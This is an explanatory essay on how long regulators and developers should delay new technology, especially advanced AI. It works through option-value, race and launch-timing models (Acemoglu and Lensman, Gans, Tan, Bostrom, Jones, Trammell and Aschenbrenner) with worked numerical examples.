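The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. When the Commission proposed the change, it said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

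The pacing problem cannot fully explain why the law's high-risk duties will start so late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that generative AI spread faster than policy could develop, with many risks becoming apparent only after wide deployment. But the duties for general-purpose models began less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while the high-risk duties, which the Commission had planned before ChatGPT existed, will begin more than six and a half years after the original proposal. Turning general duties into detailed standards also took longer than expected.

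The Omnibus also delayed the rules without delaying the technology, so employers can keep buying hiring software for another 16 months before the duties apply. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, more systems will be exempt. The extra time may produce better standards, but it also lets the technology become more entrenched.

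Parts of the Act follow Collingridge's advice. The Commission can change the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses without a new law. But making a law easy to correct also makes it easier to weaken. Many European companies asked for a postponement and got one.

### When does waiting help?

A control is worth p × B − C, where p is the chance that regulators choose the right one, B is the harm it would prevent and C is the cost of imposing it. Waiting helps if p × B rises by more than C does.

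For example, suppose a technology will do 100 units of harm without the right control, 10 of them in the first year of wide use. (These numbers are invented.)

| What regulators do | Chance of choosing the right control | Harm it could prevent | Cost of imposing it | Value of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 percent | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Watch for a year while the technology spreads | 60 percent | 90 | 35 | 19 |
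| Delay deployment for a year and study the risks | 50 percent | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Delay deployment for a year and learn nothing | 30 percent | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The dilemma here is that regulators do almost equally well whether they act now or watch for a year. Watching doubles their chance of choosing correctly, but the technology becomes more entrenched in the meantime, which offsets the gain. Delaying deployment eases the dilemma because regulators can learn more without the technology becoming more entrenched. A year's delay is worthwhile if people lose less than 20 units of benefit by going without the technology for that year.

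If nobody learns anything during a delay, the control is still worth 20 units, and people lose a year's benefits. This can happen because nobody pays for the research, or because the harm appears only once the technology is in use, as when it depends on how millions of people change their habits. Parson's example is the effect of smartphones on adolescents' social lives, which a laboratory could hardly have revealed.

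In such cases, a limited release may be better than a full release or none. If a trial raised the chance of choosing correctly to 60 percent and the cost of control to only 15 units, control would be worth about 45 units, minus any harm done during the trial. Economists' formal models of learning by use address how large such a trial should be.

A country that delays alone may learn from harm elsewhere without suffering it. But foreign firms may settle the technology's design in the meantime, making changes expensive everywhere. The net delay across all countries therefore limits how much entrenchment a restriction can prevent.

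Recent writers on AI mostly use the dilemma to argue for acting early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse because companies deploy it continuously in high-stakes sectors, where the damage may be serious before people recognise it. It also notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, and favours rules that adapt to new evidence. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, is more cautious, treating early action as easy but uncertain and later action as better informed but more expensive.

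*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies the dilemma to the possibility that AI systems could become conscious. It argues that governments should start building institutions for this now, while AI designs are still changing, rather than wait for proof. It also describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's more drastic proposal of a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at or risks creating artificial experience. The institutions are easier to defend by Collingridge's standard, because governments could close them with little loss if they proved unnecessary. A moratorium lasting decades would do more harm if it were a mistake. How much people learned during it would depend on whether scientists could study consciousness without building the systems it banned.

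None of these works measures how quickly AI is becoming entrenched, and the speed probably depends on how developers release it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace or withdraw it, although customers who have built their work around it will object. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can copy them, and the company can no longer withdraw the model. Delaying publication of the weights keeps that option open, even if the company already sells access to the model.

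## When is it worth waiting to learn more about the harms?

Economists use the term "option value" for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, such as the choice to withdraw an AI model. The idea came from disputes over nature conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both studied projects that would permanently destroy something of uncertain worth. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

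The usual cost-benefit analysis replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average and compares that with the value of the road. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. The average leaves out the chance to decide later with better information. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a landowner who keeps a forest for one period and then learns what it is worth. Keeping it from then on brings a total of 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if not, while clearing it then brings 140 either way. An owner who waits can choose the better result after learning the forest's value, but an owner who has already cleared the forest has no choice left to make.

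### A year's wait for a test

The same reasoning applies to a new technology. In an invented example, one yields 10 in its first year and, if it is safe, 200 over all later years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. Deploying it now is worth 10 + 180 − 100 = 90 on average, so deploying it now is justified under the usual analysis.

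But suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the technology is dangerous. A government that waits gives up the first year's benefit of 10 and then deploys the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 180 on average, twice as much as deploying now, even though deploying now is also worthwhile on average.

Real tests miss some dangers. If the test detects a danger with probability d, the expected loss after testing is 100 × (1 − d), and waiting is worth 80 + 100d. This exceeds 90 only when d is greater than 0.1, so it is not worth waiting a year for a test that catches fewer than one danger in ten.

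| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 90 |
| Wait for a test that catches every danger | 180 |
| Wait for a test that catches half | 130 |
| Wait for a test that catches one in ten | 90 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 80 |

Such a poor test is good enough here only because waiting a year loses little. If the technology yielded 60 in its first year, the test would have to catch more than 60 percent of dangers. False alarms also raise the requirement. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe technologies as dangerous, and the government then abandoned them, the average loss from these errors would be 9, and the test would have to catch more than 19 percent of dangers.

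The case for waiting also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the government could discover the danger after deployment and withdraw the technology after losing only 50, deploying now would be worth 10 + 180 − 5 = 185, and even a perfect test would not justify the wait.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value". Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, the quasi-option value, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. With a perfect test it is 180 − 80 = 100. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's version, developed for business investment, is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never. Here it is 180 − 90 = 90, which is lower by the 10 that the government gives up in the first year by waiting. With a test that catches one danger in twenty, the quasi-option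 value is still 5, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because learning is worth less than the 10 given up by waiting. Showing that a delay would teach us something is therefore not enough to show that the delay is worthwhile.

Few people have measured option value. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. The early theoretical results concerned all-or-nothing choices, and when people choose how much to invest, irreversibility does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

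Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay saves a government from spending money it cannot recover but allows irreversible warming.

### Learning as time passes

A government can also let a technology into some industries before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast it should let the technology spread. In their model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back to the old one.

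Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance of a future disaster falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years it is about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others later, typically slowly at first and then faster.

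In the example, half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means faster-growing damage. Also, when output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. At their discount rate of 4 percent a year, a year's delay loses about 1.4 percent of the total value of output that grows by 2.6 percent a year, but only 0.2 percent if it grows by 3.8 percent.

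The point about short delays depends heavily on the discount rate, because the 3.8 percent growth rate is so close to the 4 percent discount rate. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the same delays would cost 5.4 and 4.2 percent, which are proportionally much closer. The whole result also holds only if the damage is large. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the new technology produces there, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

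Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate in every industry slows adoption but cannot change the order in which industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

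Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that people learn about the harms at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early use might teach people more, but leave that case to future work.

### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024) considers that case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls learning that needs no real-world use "lab learning", and thinks it works well when lab conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as in Parson's smartphone example. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or help them by giving each one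 a personal tutor.

Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of detecting harm in the first rises with the scale of use. For illustration, suppose that full use yields a benefit of 1 in each period but also does 4 of damage if the technology is harmful. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and half-scale use has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. The table shows the best scale of use in the first period. For comparison, the last column assumes a laboratory test that detects half of all harmful technologies.

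| Chance the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory test, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Full use | Full use | 67 percent | None |
| 27 percent | None | Full use | 45 percent | None |
| 35 percent | None | Full use | None | None |

When people can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn from using it is a reason to start sooner. At a 35 percent chance of harm, full use loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But people continue into the second period only if the technology has proved harmless, which gains 0.65 on average, more than the first-period loss.

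When people cannot withdraw a technology once it is deployed, the best choice is often a limited trial. At a 20 percent chance of harm, someone who would otherwise deploy the technology everywhere should hold some of it back. At 27 percent, someone who would otherwise reject it should try it on a moderate scale. If a laboratory test is available, it is best to wait, because the test can teach people whatever they would learn from early use, and more safely.

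*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that when only real use can reveal harms, there is "no reason to delay" and a new reason to accelerate. That is right for harms people can undo, but Gans's own results support more caution when adoption is irreversible. Gans also focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and sets aside catastrophe. People can't rely on use to teach them about a single unrecoverable disaster, because they would learn too late to prevent it.

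Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require an experiment in a controlled setting (a sandbox). After an experiment, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society, while taxing the expected harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot see what developers expect.

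### Adaptive speed limits

People learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and regulators seldom know how much a company is learning in each way. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask what rule a regulator should set if it doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly what the company wants. They assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it keeps a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm. They also assume that the company can increase the scale of the technology but never reduce it.

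An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date and changes the later maximums as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow an AI system in 5 percent of hospitals this year and 20 percent next year, but keep the limit at 5 percent if the first hospitals report serious errors. To find the right limits, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company can expand more slowly, and it pays no tax or penalty below the limit.

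The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, fixed caps or any combination of them, and each would work well with some companies and badly with others. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule has a better worst-case result than the speed limit.

The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. So no rule can guarantee more than that plan is worth. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than the plan. Suppose the company has private test results and stays at 2 percent of hospitals although the limit is 5 percent. It is more inclined to gamble than society, so if its results give it enough reason to hold back, society would want it to do so too. If they don't, it expands to the limit, as the regulator planned.

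The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. Other rules give the same guarantee, but they all contain the same speed limit, with payments added. A regulator might pay the company more as it gets closer to the limit. Later the regulator would want to cancel those payments, because they encourage a company with worrying private results to keep expanding. The company could foresee this and change its behaviour to influence the next set of rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the plain speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace, whatever has happened so far. The proof assumes the technology has a finite number of possible scales.

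This is a strong argument for gradual limits over a fixed ban or a tax, but it depends on companies being too bold. If a company is too cautious, perhaps because competitors would copy its product and take most of the profit, a gradual limit won't make it go faster. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how. Their model includes only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits.

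### When a rival may deploy first

The standard theory of investment also depends on a company being able to wait. *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, says that a company gives up a valuable option to wait when it invests. In a passage the OECD quotes, the book calls this lost value "an opportunity cost that must be included". Pindyck's earlier *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) says that most investments are largely irreversible and can be delayed. But if a company has a rival, the opportunity may be gone by the time the company is ready to invest.

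In the earlier example, suppose a developer gets all the benefits if it deploys first and none if its rival does. The rival will not test the technology, and a disaster would hurt both equally. Deploying now is still worth 90 to the developer. If it waits for a perfect test, it gains 180 on average if the rival also waits, but loses 100 on average if the rival deploys. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the rival deploys during the year is below 32 percent. If the rival's disasters hurt only the rival, waiting would be better as long as that chance was below 50 percent.

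Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the option to wait loses almost all its value in a race of this kind. If the rival is certain to deploy, the developer faces the same expected loss of 100 whether or not it waits, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. If the potential loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the developer expects to lose 810 by deploying and 1,000 by waiting. It therefore deploys a technology that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

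In Tan's model, a leader and a follower compete for a prize V. Let p be the probability that the technology is safe, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the leader gets pV − (1 − p)D − I and the follower gets −(1 − p)D. Both bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/p. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p. With p at 90 percent, D at 1,000 and I at 10, developers will race for any prize above about 11, although deploying loses them money on average unless the prize exceeds about 122.

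The cancellation is correct, but it applies only if somebody is about to deploy anyway. If the developer's restraint may mean that nobody deploys an untested technology, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With a loss of 10,000, the developer in the example should wait unless the chance of the rival deploying exceeds 84 percent, compared with 32 percent when the loss was 1,000. Tan acknowledges a similar result in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where developers who have not yet begun to race can sustain cooperation if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan thinks the AI race is past that stage, but that is a judgement about what the rivals expect of each other, and it can't be derived from the algebra.

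Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Sharing the prize makes coming second less bad, and requiring developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate penalizes only the leader. The deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan admits nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still help. Checks on rivals' progress help too, because a developer that knows its lead is longer than the safety test can finish the test without being overtaken. But near the end of the race, a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

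Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more hopeful about races in which each side can see what the other is doing. In their model, the risk comes from pushing the technology further, and companies that stop still earn money from what they have already built. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival's technology stayed as it was. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. Both companies stop without any enforcement, but later than a single company with no competitor might have.

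Both companies may keep going until disaster is certain if it takes too long to detect that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop and then follow. The companies in this model never learn more about the danger, and stopping is permanent, so the model shows when companies can hold back despite competition but not what a pause for testing would be worth.

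Breaches of an agreement to slow down are harder to detect when AI companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such an agreement, in which rivals can observe a new capability only after a lag. A longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

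## How long a delay is a given fall in catastrophe risk worth?

Suppose that whoever controls a dangerous technology can choose when to deploy it, because no rival is about to do so. Each year of delay allows safety work that makes deployment less risky, but also leaves people exposed to other dangers that the technology might remove. Binder published a minimal model of this choice for advanced AI in 2021.

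The model needs three numbers. The background hazard, m, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe from some other cause. The step risk today, p0, is the chance that deploying the technology now would itself cause a catastrophe. Safety work lowers the step risk at a yearly rate g, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−gt). If a successful deployment ends the background danger, the chance of surviving both the wait and the deployment is

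e^(−mt) × (1 − p0 e^(−gt)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that deployment then succeeds.

To find the best date, let p be the step risk at some moment. Safety work is lowering it at a rate of gp a year, which is the gain from waiting. The loss is m(1 − p) a year, because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if deployment would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while gp is larger than m(1 − p), so the best time to deploy is when the two are equal, which happens at

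p = m/(m + g).

The step risk takes (1/g) × ln(p0(m + g)/m) years to fall to that level. If it is already at or below that level, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the step risk is 20 percent today and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. Deploying immediately would give an 80 percent chance of survival.

| Background hazard per year | Step risk at which to deploy | Best delay | Chance of survival |
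|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 30 years | 96 percent |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 8 years | 84 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 20 percent | None | 80 percent |

Faster safety work does not always justify a longer delay. At a background hazard of 1 percent, waiting is pointless if g is below 4 percent a year, because safety improves too slowly to offset the danger of waiting. The best delay is eight years when g is 10 percent, but less than five when g is 50 percent, because most of the safety work is done sooner.

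### Humanity or the people alive now

The right background hazard, m, depends on what the decision maker wants to protect. If the aim is for humanity to survive, m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and one guess is 0.1 percent. If the aim is for the people now alive to survive, m must also include ordinary deaths. People have about 40 years left on average, so m is about 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. With the same technology and the same safety research, the first aim justifies a 30-year delay and the second justifies none.

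Philosophers call the first view impersonal, because it also counts future generations who may or may not come to exist. The second is a person-affecting view, which here counts only benefits and harms to existing people.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If humanity survives, it could settle other star systems and last for billions of years, and one percent of just one billion years is 10 million. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of that future, whereas an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some equally permanent ruin, would lose nearly all of it.

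This doesn't mean anyone should plan to wait that long, since other dangers would probably destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, that the total risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. Even if these were the only background dangers, the best delay in the example would be about 99 years. Each tenfold reduction in the background hazard adds only about 23 years, because little step risk is left by then.

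Governments may also have a higher m than humanity does. A government that believes it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would deploy once the step risk fell to 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 percent. If researchers found a technique that cut the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent, this government would deploy immediately. The technique could raise the total risk if a more patient country would otherwise have deployed first.

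### Counting only existing people

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today. He supposes that it would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everybody with probability x, it increases average remaining life whenever

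(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because superintelligence is assumed to add so many years. If it added only 20, for an average of 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When safety work can reduce the risk, a later launch may be better than either. Bostrom adds up the years people live before the launch and the years they can expect after it. His rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + g), where m0 is today's death rate of 2.5 percent and m1 is the later rate of 0.07 percent. This rule is nearly the same as the one in the simpler model and gives the following delays.

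| Risk if launched today | Falls 1 percent a year | Falls 5 percent a year | Falls 10 percent a year | Falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20 percent | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

(These are proportional falls, so a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent becomes 45 percent.)

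People may also care less about years in the distant future, expect life after the launch to be better, or dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom adds each of these to the model. The next table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay at 20 percent risk | Best delay at 50 percent risk |
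|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3 percent less for each year of waiting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are moderately averse to risk | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the extra life lies centuries away. If life after the launch would be much better, though, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But with these rates, an immediate launch is never best when the risk is above 34 percent, however good the life that follows. The degree of risk aversion comes from studies of how people value additional years of life. Those studies covered ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to a lifespan of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

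### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety work will probably advance faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once that system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress will then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to its earlier pace for several years, and very slow after that.

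The launch rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the system has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe when it first becomes available, and safety work halves that risk in a year. At that rate of progress, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3 percent, so it is still worthwhile as the risk approaches 10 percent at the end of the year. But if safety work then reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only at risks above 32 percent, so the pause should end.

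In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from months to a few years. If the decision maker can also speed up the stage before the pause, it is often best to do so, because the period when safety work achieves most then starts sooner. In one case where a capable system would normally take five years, the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years.

This conclusion depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a conjecture about systems that nobody has built. It also requires that somebody can pause at the final stage. A company that hurries to that stage may have competitors too close behind for it to pause.

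Bostrom also separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and researchers repeat a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. Leaving aside the safety improvements, one pass would lower that estimate to about 20 percent and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent. The best plan then depends on the results, with an early launch after repeated passes and a later one after failures. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, but only if the people in charge will delay when a system fails a test.

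### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom states that the models support no particular policy. They leave out future generations and treat the launch date as something one person can set. They also average over people with different interests. Someone who is 85, seriously ill or living a miserable life has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the best delay.

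He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Development could move elsewhere, continue in secret or jump ahead once the pause ends. A pause might come too early, leading people to think it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. Development might move into the military if the rules exempt national security. Paperwork could displace real safety work, and enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state control. A temporary pause might become permanent, partly because each new group of decision makers could find its own reasons to wait.

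Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these problems are. He thinks they are less of a concern when the leading developer voluntarily pauses and uses up part of its lead, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the delays in his tables.

### Objections to counting years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes Bostrom for publishing the analysis that excludes future generations and postponing the one that includes them. He calls the paper's statement of this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown a reckless conclusion while policymakers act on it. He also thinks the calculation leaves out what people want. In his view, most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.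 He cites no survey, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because people can care about their descendants or humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan.

Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out this requirement. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation would raise their life expectancy, but a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

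Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a reasonable ethics, worth analysing separately, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He adds that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. Critics answer that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction, and that governments do plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. The critics are right to distinguish the two. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival could change the best date considerably, because extinction would eliminate the whole future at once.

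Another objection to the 97 percent threshold is that the model adds up expected years of life, so it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The gamble with everyone's life is arguably worse, because if it fails, nobody survives to have children or rebuild.

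Bostrom replies that the threshold shows when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He also thinks deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed. The first reply is fair for the simplest model, but launching at a high risk can also be the best choice in the later models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model still leaves a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

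Critics also ask why only superintelligence could extend life. Bostrom accepts that better medicine from another source would justify a longer delay. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly designed or controlled superintelligence might leave people alive in terrible conditions.

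Some people who favour faster development object that the impersonal case for delay usually treats a future run by AI systems as worthless, even though those systems might be conscious and have good lives. They argue that if nobody knows whether the systems' values would be better or worse than human ones, uncertainty gives no reason to prefer delay. The harm of delay to existing people is more definite, because some will die of diseases that AI could have cured sooner. Past delays to medicines show that such losses can happen.

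In the simpler timing model, if AI lives would give a future without humans half the value of one with them, the effect is the same as halving the step risk. The best delay falls from 30 years to 23 at a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and from eight years to one at 1 percent. The argument about cures depends more on the risk being low, because a catastrophe would also kill the patients an earlier cure was meant to save.

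### Economic growth against extinction

AI could bring faster economic growth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for that growth. In his first model, society decides how long to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. At these rates, using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, each additional dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so they should eventually stop using AI.

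How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. If γ is 1, a given percentage rise in income is equally valuable to rich and poor. A year of life is then worth ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold, so society should stop after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. But if AI carries a 2 percent yearly risk, society should not use it at all in either case.

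In a second model, Jones compares never using AI with adopting it permanently and facing a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Value of γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

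When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better consumption can make a life. Lower death rates justify a much larger risk, because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away, and this is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. His measure of risk aversion applies to the length of life and Jones's γ applies to consumption, so the two can't be compared directly.

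In this model, caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious. If AI only raises consumption, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk. But if AI also halves the death rate permanently, Jones finds that giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all later generations live longer. His calculation also counts the larger population that results from a lower death rate as a benefit, so someone who doesn't think that additional people make the world better need not accept this result.

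These limits show when adopting AI is better than never adopting it, so they can't show that adopting it now is better than waiting. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. If the risk were 20 percent and fell at a rate of 10 percent a year, it would take about 14 years to reach the 4.9 percent limit, and waiting longer might be better still.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

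The models so far assume that safety improves as years pass. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that danger depends on the level of technology. For example, a level might be dangerous because people can engineer viruses, and later levels safer because people can detect new diseases and make vaccines quickly. On this assumption, moving through the dangerous levels faster reduces the total risk.

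Suppose humanity will spend 50 years at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year before reaching a safe one. The cumulative hazard is 0.10. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the cumulative hazard is 0.05. Faster progress may raise the danger this year by bringing the dangerous period closer, but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If no later level is safe enough, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances.

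Stopping would not be safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

They also argue that growth makes people willing to spend more on safety. A richer society can give up more consumption with less hardship than a poor one, and its members have more valuable lives to protect. The yearly danger may therefore rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. This requires governments to respond well to the danger, and the benefit of extra wealth must shrink quickly enough as people get richer for safety to become the better purchase.

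Faster growth can increase the total risk if protective policies improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of this, the total risk stays finite if technology advances slowly enough, and humanity may survive indefinitely. If technology advances too fast for the policies to keep up, catastrophe becomes certain. Their main result assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together, so we can infer little from it about accelerating AI alone.

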